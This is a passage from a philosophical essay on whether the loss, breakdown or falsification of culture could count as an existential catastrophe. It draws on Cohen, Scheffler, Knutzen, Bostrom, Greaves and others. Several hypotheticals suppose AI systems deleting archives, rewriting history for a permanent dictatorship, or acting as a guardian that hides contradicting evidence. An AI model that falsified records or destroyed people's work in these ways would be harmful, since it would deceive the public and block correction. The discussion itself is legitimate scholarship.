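4. So its destruction is a reason for regret, even if something better takes its place.

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's example of a person who destroys a fine statue to make way for a somewhat better one. AI makes this kind of exchange much easier. A system might write a thousand new Breton ballads, each as good as the old ones that nobody sings any more. By Cohen's reasoning, the new ballads would not cancel the loss of the old ones.

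Cohen does not say how much the loss should weigh against other things. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him explaining that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. His view therefore offers little help to a city council that can pay for a museum or a clinic but not both.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges actions by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. Losing an original Picasso is bad even if perfect replicas survive, because he never touched the replicas. This kind of history matters much less for a news article that only ever existed online. If an agent deletes the file, an exact copy is just as good, so the loss comes only when the last copy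 is gone.

Nebel raises a problem for Cohen that bears on falsified records. Aristotle's *Poetics* had a second book, now lost. Suppose scholars found a fake version by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could recover the original only by destroying the fake. Cohen's principle seems to get this choice the wrong way round, because it gives them a reason to keep the fake, which exists and has some value of its own, but no reason to recover the original.

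The forged chapters of China's *Documents* were a real case of this kind, but nobody had to choose, because scholars could keep the chapters and label them as forgeries. That is probably the right way to treat most false records that people have come to love.

Nebel also points out that nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, even if it has final value. He proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people have a reason to preserve it when lasting longer would be good *for it*. Ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, and grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture. Making a new sculpture does not compensate, because in his view coming into existence does not make anything better off than if it had never existed.

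It is strange to say that something is good for a sculpture, and even stranger to say it of a language. Nebel acknowledges a narrower view, on which only people and other sentient beings can be better or worse off. If that view is right, his principle gives no reason to protect paintings or songs.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks what would make the destruction of mankind so bad. Classical utilitarians would point to all the happiness that would be lost. Others would point to the loss of what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. For them, the highest achievements matter most, and these would come in future generations. Knutzen quotes this passage in *Unfinished Business* (2023).

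The passage is about future achievements, so it gives little reason to object to burning old paintings, unless later painters would have learned from them. It gives a stronger reason to object to a future in which people stop painting. Johann Frick, by contrast, counts humanity's sense of history and its cultural traditions among the things that give the species final value, so on his view losing the past would matter too.

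A common reply is that a painting nobody will ever see has no value. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Sidgwick had held that beauty has no value unless some mind is aware of it, and many people agree with him. Knutzen gives a similar example, in which people hold up lights that form a lovely pattern visible only from space. If nobody is in space to see it and the people on the ground get nothing out of it, the exercise is pointless.

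The reply is much stronger against the claim that art has final value after extinction than against the claim that it has final value while people still exist. After extinction nobody can look at a painting, but after a museum fire there are still eight billion people who might have seen the paintings that burned. The reply still has some force against keeping boxes of paper that nobody will open, but archivists can rarely tell which boxes those are. For example, a bishop's mitre contained a scrap of a Norse tale, which the bishop presumably thought was only stiffening.

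### Wanting what we value to last

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler begins with people's attitudes rather than the value of objects. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to continue. People value their languages, religions and crafts, so they have a reason to want these to outlast them. According to Knutzen, Scheffler would say that extinction is bad because it would end the culturally and historically defined form of life that people are attached to.

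In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He suspects that many of their activities would seem pointless to them, even though they would not die any sooner.

The example can be changed so that nobody dies. Suppose that thirty days after the reader's death, everyone who speaks her language will switch to another one, and nobody will ever read the old one again. She may well stop working if she is translating Shakespeare into Faroese, but if she is a dentist, she will probably go to work as usual. The end of a culture would make fewer activities pointless than the end of humanity would, but some people spend most of their time on those activities.

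Because the argument depends on attachment, it works best for living culture and for famous originals, and poorly for unread archives. It also gives outsiders no reason to act. Scheffler does not think that people must care about every valuable thing, so on his account someone who has never heard of the Marubo has no reason of her own to want their body painting to continue. Nebel objects that he doesn't value opera or Slavic literature but would still be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily save them. An outsider could still act for the sake of the people who would be hurt, but that reason comes from the welfare argument.

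Attachment also changes after a loss. People living in 2150 will be attached to the songs they grew up with, so the loss of older songs will be bad only from the standpoint of people who remember them. The children of Gapun, who grew up speaking Tok Pisin, could hardly become attached to Tayap, their parents' language.

People can become attached to a falsehood as well. In 1817 the Czech scholar Václav Hanka announced that he had found a medieval manuscript of epic poems, and Czech patriots treasured it as proof of an ancient national literature. When scholars, including the future president Tomáš Masaryk, argued in 1886 that it was a modern fake, newspapers called them traitors. Scheffler's account covers only things that are worth valuing, and the poems have some merit as poems, but the patriots valued them mainly for their supposed age. Their attachment gave them a reason to preserve the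 poems but didn't justify defending the false date.

### Debts to the dead

If people's attachment to what is lost cannot explain why the loss is bad once those people have died, perhaps the loss wrongs the dead themselves. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that deliberately causing human extinction would wrong people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. They aim the argument at those who think an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, and who might therefore see nothing wrong with extinction if everyone alive agreed to it.

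The argument begins with a liver transplant. A stranger called Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, who will die without it, although the operation will shorten Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. From this Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle, and the argument about extinction follows:

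1. If someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then that person wrongs her by failing to promote the good.
2. Many people in the past made such sacrifices for posterity.
3. Extinction would cut short the good that their sacrifices made possible.
4. So causing extinction would wrong them.

Erasing what the dead made would sometimes waste their sacrifices too. In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and several dozen colleagues secretly collected diaries, posters, school essays and reports, and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans so that people would know what had happened there. Only three of the group survived the war. Searchers dug up two of the caches, in 1946 and 1950. Destroying or falsifying those papers would ruin what the group risked their lives to preserve, which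 is about as close as a cultural loss can get to Jeff's drinking.

Most sacrifices in history had other aims. A soldier who died so that his children could grow up safely succeeded if they did, and deleting the last file that contains his name does not undo this. He may still have a claim to be remembered, but that claim needs a separate argument. By this reasoning, losing an original painting wrongs the painter only if she gave up a great deal to make it and the copies can't do the good she intended.

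The same reasoning applies to living culture when people suffered to keep it going. From 1864 to 1904 the Russian Empire banned Lithuanian books in the Latin alphabet, and smugglers carried them over the border from Prussia at the risk of exile or death. If Lithuanians let their language lapse because English-speaking AI assistants were slightly more convenient, they would waste much of what the smugglers achieved.

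In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns says the original argument is ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks it assumes, without support, that bringing people into existence with good lives benefits them and that this benefit matters.

Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, defend their view against both. Part of the dispute is about trust. Finneron-Burns imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they betray no trust, because they never agreed to anything, and nobody alive today has agreed to anything with the dead either. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust, though they may have a good enough excuse, because a giver can trust people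 to take account of the moral reasons her gift creates even without an agreement.

They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, rather than just worthwhile or not, so they don't need to say exactly when its benefits are complete. This seems right for the Warsaw papers. Storing them safely makes the group's sacrifice more worthwhile than losing them would, and reading them makes it more worthwhile still.

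Kaczmarek and Beard answer that, under most moral theories, a good life can be good for the person who lives it even if she would otherwise never have existed. People born since the Cold War are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war, although many would not have been born if it had happened. Kaczmarek and Beard claim that failing to provide the benefits of existence makes past sacrifices less worthwhile, which wrongs the people who made them. They do not claim that these benefits are themselves a reason to create people. Finneron-Burns's objection is much weaker against the argument about culture, because most of those who would use the Warsaw archive in the next few decades are already alive.

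The argument has a different weakness when applied to culture. Kaczmarek and Beard say the wrong is ignoring the reasons a sacrifice creates, not going against the giver's wishes. This is sensible, because the wishes of the dead conflict. Some missionaries died trying to end religions that other people died to keep. But if wishes don't bind, descendants who find a better use for what they inherited may wrong nobody by letting the old use lapse. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept limits on what the dead can ask. For instance, nobody has to sacrifice more than the benefactor did, and an obligation to the past should broadly suit the long-term interests of the living. A Lithuanian teenager whose career depends on English could reasonably cite these limits to justify speaking English at home.

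Knutzen doubts that debts to the past are a reason to keep the species going, but he thinks people should memorialise past wrongs and make amends for them. That duty hardly matters in a debate about extinction, because nobody would be left to make amends. After a cultural loss, however, descendants of the wrongdoers and the victims would still be alive. If AI systems had replaced the record of a massacre with a false account, the killers' descendants might sincerely believe they owed nothing.

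### Unfinished projects

Ending humanity might also be like stopping a story halfway through. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term projects were unfinished. He regarded this as a personal preference and did not try to prove it.

Knutzen tries to turn the feeling into an argument, which is also called "unfinished business" but is separate from Kaczmarek and Beard's. Some collective projects have a goal that would be valuable to reach and that people have already made progress towards. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature. If reaching or approaching such a goal is valuable, then anything that stops the project prevents something valuable. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners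 share in a victory they never see.

Knutzen argues that this value is separate from welfare. If physicists one day found a single theory of all physical forces, and it made nobody's life better, he thinks the discovery would still make humanity's future more meaningful. A critic could answer that it would be as pointless as the lights that nobody sees. Knutzen has some sympathy with this, but replies that the critic is simply assuming that only welfare matters. He leaves open how much weight meaning should have.

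Applied to cultural loss, the argument gives a strong reason to protect scientific records. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses on clay tablets, and modern researchers use the tablets to work out how the Earth's rotation has slowed. Nobody can observe those eclipses again. A false eclipse record could do more damage than a missing one, because researchers would build on it. Losing the original tablets would matter less to this research if accurate copies survived.

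It is less clear whether the project would fail if AI systems took it over. In Knutzen's account, future human beings continue the project. If an AI system produced a correct theory of nature that no person could follow, it would be odd to say that humanity had reached its goal of understanding nature. If people could learn the theory from the system, they would come closer to the goal, though they would have done less of the work themselves.

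Knutzen thinks art is different because it has no goal that anyone could reach. He repeats the story that Picasso came out of the painted cave at Lascaux and said, "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". In Knutzen's terms, art may have *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, but it lacks *progress-value*, the value of moving towards a worthwhile goal. So his argument gives no direct reason to regret the end of art.

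Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that Knutzen's argument is too narrow. If the meaning of humanity's history is like the meaning of a single life, it should depend on the same sorts of things. Masny follows the philosopher Susan Wolf, who holds that a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects, including making art and helping others as well as seeking knowledge. Unlike the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun in the 1880s, art can never be finished, so people would always have a reason of this kind to continue.

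Knutzen also accepts that if humanity had never started any such projects, his argument would give no reason to think its extinction bad. Masny disagrees. He imagines a human species that drifts along in "hazy passivity", with no science, no art and no attempts to improve the world, and argues that it would still have a reason to begin something worthwhile, just as a person in that state would.

Masny's point may be the most useful in this literature for thinking about AI, though he does not mention AI. A population might have AI systems write its books, run its research and compose its music, and forget that it ever did these things itself. Its people might be happy, and attached only to what the systems give them. If Masny is right, they would still be missing something, because watching is not active engagement. They could also start again, because they would not need to recover any lost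 work to write a new one.

Masny and Knutzen also disagree about time. Masny thinks that history would be about equally meaningful whether billions of people finished the project of science in five decades or the same number finished it with the same effort over five thousand years. If so, a loss of records that delayed science by a century would take away little meaning, as long as people eventually finished the work. It could still greatly reduce welfare, because new medicines would reach patients a century later.

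Knutzen says that Scheffler, unlike him, emphasizes preserving culture and leaves out the value of developing it. Losing old works is therefore a different harm from ceasing to make new ones. A software failure could wipe out every novel written in a country before 2030 while people there keep writing. Another country could still have all its old novels but no one writing new ones, because AI systems supply all the stories people want.

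Cohen and Scheffler give reasons to regret what happened in the first country, where readers lost existing books they loved. Parfit's passage and Masny's argument apply more to the second, where human literature has stopped. The two harms are connected because novelists learn partly from older novels, so a country that had lost them all might write worse ones for a while. But anyone who asks how bad a cultural loss would be has to say which harm they mean. Good archives would help the second country only if people there started writing again, by giving them books to learn from.

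### When forgetting does good

Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, argues that the significance of what people do does not depend on how long humanity survives. The same reasoning applies to works of art. If an AI agent deletes a composer's music in 2090, it does not follow that she wasted her life in the 2020s, when audiences loved it.

Trisel's argument that the composer's efforts keep their value is a good answer to anyone who feels that nothing is worth doing unless it lasts. But people born after 2090, who would have liked to hear the music, have still missed something.

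Forgetting can also help people live together, even when the record survives. After a civil war ended in 403 BC, the citizens of Athens swore not to hold past wrongs against one another, apart from those of a few leading oligarchs. Spain's parliament passed an amnesty in 1977, two years after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco, and politicians largely agreed not to argue about the civil war. Both agreements probably helped keep the peace, and neither required anyone to destroy evidence. Athenian writers described the crimes in detail, and from about 2000 Spanish families used documents and old people's memories to find their relatives' graves. A country can decide to stop talking about something and later change its mind, as long as the evidence exists.

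Some traditions deserve to end. Foot-binding died out in China during the twentieth century, and few people regret it. This is consistent with the views of Cohen, who wants to conserve only what is valuable, and Nebel, who remarks that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party without giving anyone a reason to help it. But it means a break in transmission is not bad in itself. A false record of foot-binding would be much harder to defend, because the women who suffered from it have a claim to an honest account, and museums can display the shoes without anyone continuing the practice.

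The argument that some traditions are better lost is easy to misuse. The Canadian government funded residential schools for Indigenous children from the nineteenth century until the 1990s, and officials claimed to be rescuing the children from backward ways of life. Staff punished the children for speaking their own languages. People who live by a tradition usually know more about its worth than outsiders do, although those it harms most, such as girls whose mothers bound their feet, may have had the least say in keeping it.

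## Would cultural loss count as an existential catastrophe?

A loss can be bad for several of these reasons and still be much less bad than the end of humanity. People who study threats to humanity's whole future reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for events on roughly that scale. Cultural loss fits some of their definitions better than others.

### Where Bostrom puts a burned Picasso

Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, ranging from one person to a region, the whole world, many generations ("trans-generational"), or all or almost all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity is how badly the risk affects those people. An imperceptible loss is barely noticeable, an endurable one does significant harm without completely ruining people's quality of life, and a crushing one kills them or drastically and permanently reduces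 their quality of life. Existential risks are pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity.

Both of Bostrom's cultural examples apparently have pan-generational scope, but he treats the loss of one Picasso as imperceptible and the "destruction of cultural heritage" as endurable. If so, the destruction of heritage falls short of an existential catastrophe only because it isn't severe enough. Bostrom judges that people could still have tolerable lives even if the heritage were never recovered.

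He does not defend this judgement, and for museum objects he hardly needs to, since most people alive today have never seen a Picasso in person. But "cultural heritage" could also cover every language but one, or every reliable account of the past, and it is less obvious that people could endure those losses. The chart also measures severity by quality of life, which leaves out the final value that Cohen finds in existing works.

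A small people's loss is hard to place on the chart because the scope axis combines how many people are affected with how long the effects last. If the two thousand Marubo permanently lost their language, the loss would be local but would affect every later generation of Marubo.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had used a simpler chart that divided disasters into endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it. A terminal one kills them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving them far less able to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom suggested that stifling cultural or religious eras, such as "dark ages", are endurable even if they are worldwide, as long as they are temporary. He said the same of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

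Bostrom's wording about aspirations could make a cultural loss terminal for one people. A Marubo elder may be healthy and well fed and still have no chance of the life he aspires to, because nobody is left to live it with. But Bostrom's examples of local terminal disasters are genocide and permanent enslavement, so he probably had something much worse in mind.

### What the definitions require

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, including any intelligent successors to *Homo sapiens*. He divides existential catastrophes into four classes based on *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible.

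- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse for good, keep collapsing and recovering, or level off.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity gets there in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

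Cultural loss would lead to permanent stagnation if people lost technical knowledge that they could never rediscover. It might also produce a flawed realization. Bostrom mentions a future full of very happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient" of the best possible one. He does not say what the ingredient might be, but reasonable candidates include art that people make themselves and a true account of their own past. To count as an existential catastrophe, though, the future would have to be missing most of its possible value, and someone who thinks happiness makes up most of that value would not accept that the absence of human art could remove so much of it.

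In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, but she asks what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe.

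Her solution is to use *expected value*, the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. For Greaves, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently takes away a large share of the future's expected value. Leaving aside the condition of permanence, an event *C* qualifies if

E(now) − E(if *C* happens) > *α* × [E(now) − E(if humanity dies out)]

The left side is the value lost because of the event. The term in square brackets is the value that would be lost through immediate, painless extinction, and *α* is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves says that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable choice for *α*.

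Suppose the future is worth 100 units now and would be worth nothing if humanity died out. Losing every museum might reduce that value to 99, which is far too small a loss to count as an existential catastrophe. Now suppose that falsifying the world's archives has a 60% chance of permanently trapping humanity in a future worth 10, and otherwise makes no difference. The expected value falls to 46, a loss of 54%, which is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50% but not if it is 90%.

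Under this definition, the loss doesn't have to be certain to be permanent. A falsified record could count as an existential catastrophe even if one accurate copy survived in a desert cave, as long as it was very unlikely that anyone would find it and be believed.

Greaves also describes a catastrophe that most people do not know has happened. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people expect to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology makes this impossible. Greaves argues that the takeover is the catastrophe, and that finding out about the technology would only inform people of it. Her definition is therefore based on what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence of.

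The same distinction matters for a false record. If historians discovered in 2150 that their archives were fake, the catastrophe, if there was one, would be the earlier falsification. The discovery would be terrible news, but it would make things better because the historians could start looking for other evidence.

### Three tests

Taken together, the definitions suggest three tests for a cultural loss.

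1. *Is it permanent?* People would have to be very unlikely ever to regain what they lost or something of equal value.
2. *Is it drastic?* The loss would have to take away a large share of the value that humanity's future could have, so that it was comparable to extinction.
3. *Does it destroy potential?* It would have to reduce what people can go on to do, as well as what they have already made.

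The second and third tests overlap, since Greaves thinks "potential" is best understood as expected value. But it helps to apply them separately, because a loss that is enormous compared with what people have made so far can be tiny compared with what they could still make.

| Case | Permanent? | Drastic? | Destroys potential? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals lost | Yes, because nobody can remake the object Picasso touched | No, because copies keep most of what people used the originals for | No, because people can still paint | No |
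| Records lost | Partly, because people remember only some of what the records held | Usually not, unless survival or progress depended on them | Only if the survivors could not work out the missing knowledge again | Very unlikely |
| Transmission broken | Not necessarily, because learners can use the records if they want to | No for one craft, but possibly for science or moral argument | Yes, if people lose the ability or the will to start again | Possible |
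| Record falsified | It could be, because nobody knows that there is anything to correct | No for most false beliefs, but yes if they decide how the world is run | Yes, if they stop people from changing course | Possible |

A loss has to pass all three tests. The burned Picasso passes the first and fails the other two.

### The case for saying no

The case against calling cultural loss existential is that it leaves people with their capacities:

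1. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of what humanity could achieve.
2. After a cultural loss, people can still think, speak, love their children and make things.
3. People with those capacities will create a new culture, given time.
4. So cultural loss is not an existential catastrophe.

History supports the third premise, since the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries and then produced the *Iliad*. Humanity would also have a very long time to recover. Bostrom assumes, following Parfit, that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and he calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future he has in mind. If AI agents deleted every book in the world and it took ten thousand years to write others as good, the delay would take up a thousandth of one per cent of that billion years. People living during those ten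 thousand years might find this view cold, but the loss would be an endurable disaster in Bostrom's sense.

He also expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation. Music would return much sooner. If every song disappeared tomorrow, parents would be humming to their babies within a week. Anyone who calls the loss of music permanent would have to explain what stopped people from making more.

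If Cohen is right about existing things, new songs would not make up for the loss of old ones. But that loss would be existential only if the old songs were worth about as much as everything people might do in the next billion years, and nobody has argued that they are. Greaves allows in principle that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. Parfit, writing about art and science, thought the highest achievements would come in future centuries. If so, most of this non-welfare value lies in the future too.

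This argument is conclusive for lost originals and for nearly all lost records. It is weaker where the loss itself keeps people from creating something new or from noticing that they need to.

### How a false record could be enough

Suppose that a world government in 2100 uses AI systems to rewrite history so that every country that chose its own leaders ended in famine. The systems alter archives, school lessons and chatbot answers, and keep them all consistent. The government is cruel and wasteful, but its subjects, and later their grandchildren, reason sensibly from the evidence they have and conclude that choosing their own leaders would be worse.

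Historical evidence is one of the main things people use to notice that their society has gone wrong. If a false historical record keeps a government in power for as long as humanity lasts, the loss permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. This could happen with few or no deaths. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post, notes that some lasting dystopias could begin with little or no bloodshed or economic damage.

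By Greaves's definition, falsifying history counts as an existential catastrophe if it would bring about a cruel, permanent dictatorship. One might object that the dictatorship is the catastrophe and the false history only a tool. Requiring that an event count as a catastrophe only because of the bad things within the event itself would support this objection, but Greaves rejects that requirement for existential catastrophes because most of their harm is spread over the whole future. If the government's army had already made its rule permanent, rewriting history would add little to the loss and so would not be a second existential catastrophe.

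Permanence is the hardest criterion for a false record to meet. The forged chapters of China's *Documents* fooled most scholars for more than 1,300 years, but were eventually exposed. A forgery that nobody maintains seems very unlikely to survive a million years of excavations, rediscovered letters and physical measurements that contradict it. To last that long, it would probably need an active guardian, such as an AI system that keeps removing contradictory evidence as it turns up. The danger would then come from the guardian's lasting control at least as much as from the forged documents.

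Most falsehoods would also fail the second test. If everyone came to believe that Shakespeare was Dutch, the teaching of English literature would suffer, but the future would be worth about as much as before.

### How a broken practice could be enough

A break in cultural transmission could lock in poor values, because moral improvement is partly a skill that people learn from one another. In 1700 the governments of Europe's main colonial powers accepted slavery in their colonies. If AI tutors had taught every later generation the opinions of 1700, and people had stopped learning how to argue about right and wrong, slavery might never have ended, even if every early pamphlet against it had survived unread in a library.

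Bostrom gives even people who are confident in their present values a reason to worry about this. He argues that because nobody knows in detail what the best future would be, it is valuable to preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagines a genie offering humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, the future that seemed most desirable to them might in fact be dismal. A society that had lost the practice of moral argument would be badly prepared to choose, and would have no way of finding out afterwards that it had chosen badly.

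Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a slow one that he called a "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things people value have disappeared or nearly so. He was thinking of evolution and competition in the far future, not of cultural changes such as children spending their evenings with AI companions. But his example shows that an existential catastrophe can be gradual.

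Whether a cultural loss would be existential depends largely on which value people fail to pass on. If every weaver stopped teaching, humanity would lose something many people love but could still criticise itself. It would be in much more danger if people lost the habit of asking whether their laws were just. The existential argument therefore supports protecting practices such as open debate, science and the honest study of history. It gives little support to protecting languages or crafts for their own sake, except where they carry moral ideas that exist nowhere else.

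The argument also assumes that nothing would restart the practice. Teenagers have told their parents they are wrong throughout recorded history. For the break to last, something would have to stop each new generation from doing this, or keep their objections from having any effect. AI systems that shaped children's opinions from birth might do that, but a lapse of tradition alone probably would not.

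### Generations that know nothing of each other

Several philosophers have asked whether humanity could be lost even if people survive. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagines a future in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any came before it. He thinks the human species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

Frick doesn't explain how such generations could come about, and newborn babies would not survive long alone. But AI systems could conceivably raise each generation kindly, feed it well and never tell its members that they had parents. Every person would have a normal human mind. Some would probably invent songs, and someone might work out the movements of the planets. When they died, the next generation would start again with none of this culture or knowledge.

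A permanent break in all cultural transmission would pass all three tests. Humanity's potential depends on more than each person's abilities, since no one could get from counting on their fingers to quantum physics in a single lifetime. People need transmission to build on earlier work, and without it science and art could not advance beyond what one generation can achieve alone.

If only one generation forgot everything and could still teach its own children, many people would die because nobody knew how to farm or treat an infection. But the survivors could begin to accumulate knowledge again. Nearly all cultural losses in history have been milder than this, because they affected one people and only part of its culture.

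### Losing abilities and losing what people made

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a "Stupid Virus" that spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or music, or discover anything. In a second version, which she credits to a reviewer, people come to depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. She thinks many readers will say that humanity has not survived in these cases. If so, humanity must include "at least some of the abilities and achievements" of human beings, as well as their bodies.

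However, people can lose their cultural achievements without losing the ability to create more, or the reverse. In one hypothetical case, the Stupid Virus leaves every library and concert recording intact, but nobody can follow a sentence or a tune. In another, an AI agent deletes the libraries and recordings but leaves people's minds untouched. The virus is far worse for humanity's future, because people can still write new books after the deletion.

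The dependence version is harder to judge, because "ability" can mean either the capacity to learn something or the skill itself. A baby born into a society that has forgotten how to write has the capacity to learn writing but will grow up without the skill. A virus that damaged every brain would destroy the capacity, whereas heavy use of AI would at first destroy only skills, which people can relearn if they have time, a reason to try and something to learn from. So a population that let AI systems do its thinking would be badly off, but not necessarily permanently. Its situation would be closer to the Stupid Virus if the dependence lasted long enough for human brains to evolve to be less capable, or if the systems prevented anyone from practising.

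Losing products can also cause people to lose skills. If every calculus textbook and worked example disappeared, together with everyone who understood them, the next generation would still have the capacity to learn calculus but might need centuries to regain the skill. The distinction between abilities and products is therefore clearer for a novel or a painting than for a mathematics library.

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Someone who values the Great Sphinx of Giza can preserve it without wanting more Sphinxes, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace those that die. Her point is about the need for new people, but the comparison also suits culture. Physical protection can preserve original artifacts like the Sphinx, but it can't keep a culture alive without continual renewal.

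At the end of her paper, she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity has ended in the Stupid Virus scenario, in a world where everyone lives in misery, and in a world where AI systems or minds uploaded to computers replace people, even if the replacements do everything that people can do. She appeals to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the universe from what matters to us. For example, it matters to human beings which species makes music, even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe.

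Finneron-Burns's definition explains why people who fear extinction would not be comforted to hear that a few million mindless bodies will survive. But if humanity ends when flourishing ends, then it could go extinct and come back when conditions improve, which seems odd. People in terrible conditions have also made great art, as enslaved Americans did with the spirituals, and it would be strange to say that they were not part of humanity before they were freed. Finneron-Burns is describing a case in which *everyone* is wretched, so she could reply that nobody in history has been in that position.

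It is also unclear from the definition whether the culture has to be continuous with ours. If any human culture will do, humanity could lose every existing language and artwork and still survive, provided people made new ones. But ordinary cultural change over ten thousand years might count as the end of humanity if the culture has to be ours in some sense. The first reading is more plausible, but it is still hard to classify a population of healthy, clever people who enjoy AI-made films and make nothing themselves. They have reason and are perhaps flourishing, but whether they have culture depends on whether watching films is enough.

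### Whose idea of a good future?

Critics object that the standard definitions assume a particular view of what the future should be like. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call this view the "techno-utopian approach". They argue that it relies on moral assumptions most people do not share and needlessly mixes the study of extinction with beliefs about the value of the far future. The philosopher Émile Torres similarly argues in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that "potential" in this literature means becoming posthuman and settling space.

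Cultural loss illustrates the objection. In one hypothetical world, people keep all their languages and archives, live well, and make art for a million years with roughly the technology of 2050. Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, because the world never reaches technological maturity. A second world loses everything people made before 2100 and then settles the galaxy with trillions of contented people. It avoids stagnation, and Bostrom could count it as a success unless it lacked something crucial. Many people would prefer the first world, and some would be very surprised to hear it called a catastrophe.

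Bostrom says that his definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad, all things considered, though he expects that most would be. Someone who prefers the million years of art could therefore accept the label "existential catastrophe" and deny that the outcome is terrible. This is consistent, but it makes the label a poor guide to what people should prevent.

He also argues that many moral outlooks give reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". But agreement that extinction would be bad doesn't extend to the other three classes. Adams's view gives a strong reason to regret the loss of traditions in the second world, but no obvious reason to call the first world a disaster.

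His best reply is probably that people who don't know which future is best should avoid closing off options. This argument doesn't depend on valuing space travel. It supports preserving cultural variety as well as technology, since a lost tradition may contain an idea that later people need. Bostrom similarly argues that someone who is unsure whether biodiversity has final value, but sure that its loss would do no good, has a reason to prevent the loss.

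Greaves responds to moral disagreement by making the definition more flexible. For simplicity, she uses the badness of extinction as her benchmark, but she accepts that people who do not think extinction would be very bad need a different one. Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to her that a definition without value judgements might have advantages, but she isn't convinced that it would help. Counting only extinction would avoid value judgements, but would leave out outcomes such as permanent dictatorship.

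Cremer and Kemp advise studying extinction separately from the ethics of the future. This would similarly remove a contested idea of progress from the study of extinction, but it would also exclude cultural loss, which can happen without anyone dying. Their call to let more people decide what counts as a disaster, however, favors including cultural loss, because many communities would probably rank the end of their language among the worst disasters.

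Other critics question who counts as "humanity". Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, finds a discrepancy between the transhumanist claim to care about all of humanity and what a universal notion of humanity implies in practice. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's criteria for what is truly existential are too selective and that the field neglects research on genocide. The chapter reports that a JSTOR search returned 43,926 results for "genocide" and little more than 100 for "existential risk". Existential-risk researchers therefore have a large literature to learn from, especially about how peoples and their cultures end, but its size is not evidence that the end of one people threatens everyone's future, the kind of threat Bostrom's term describes.

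### Which disagreements matter

Some of these disputes are only about words. A simple check is to restate the dispute without the word "existential" and see whether the two sides still disagree about what would happen, how likely it is or how bad it would be.

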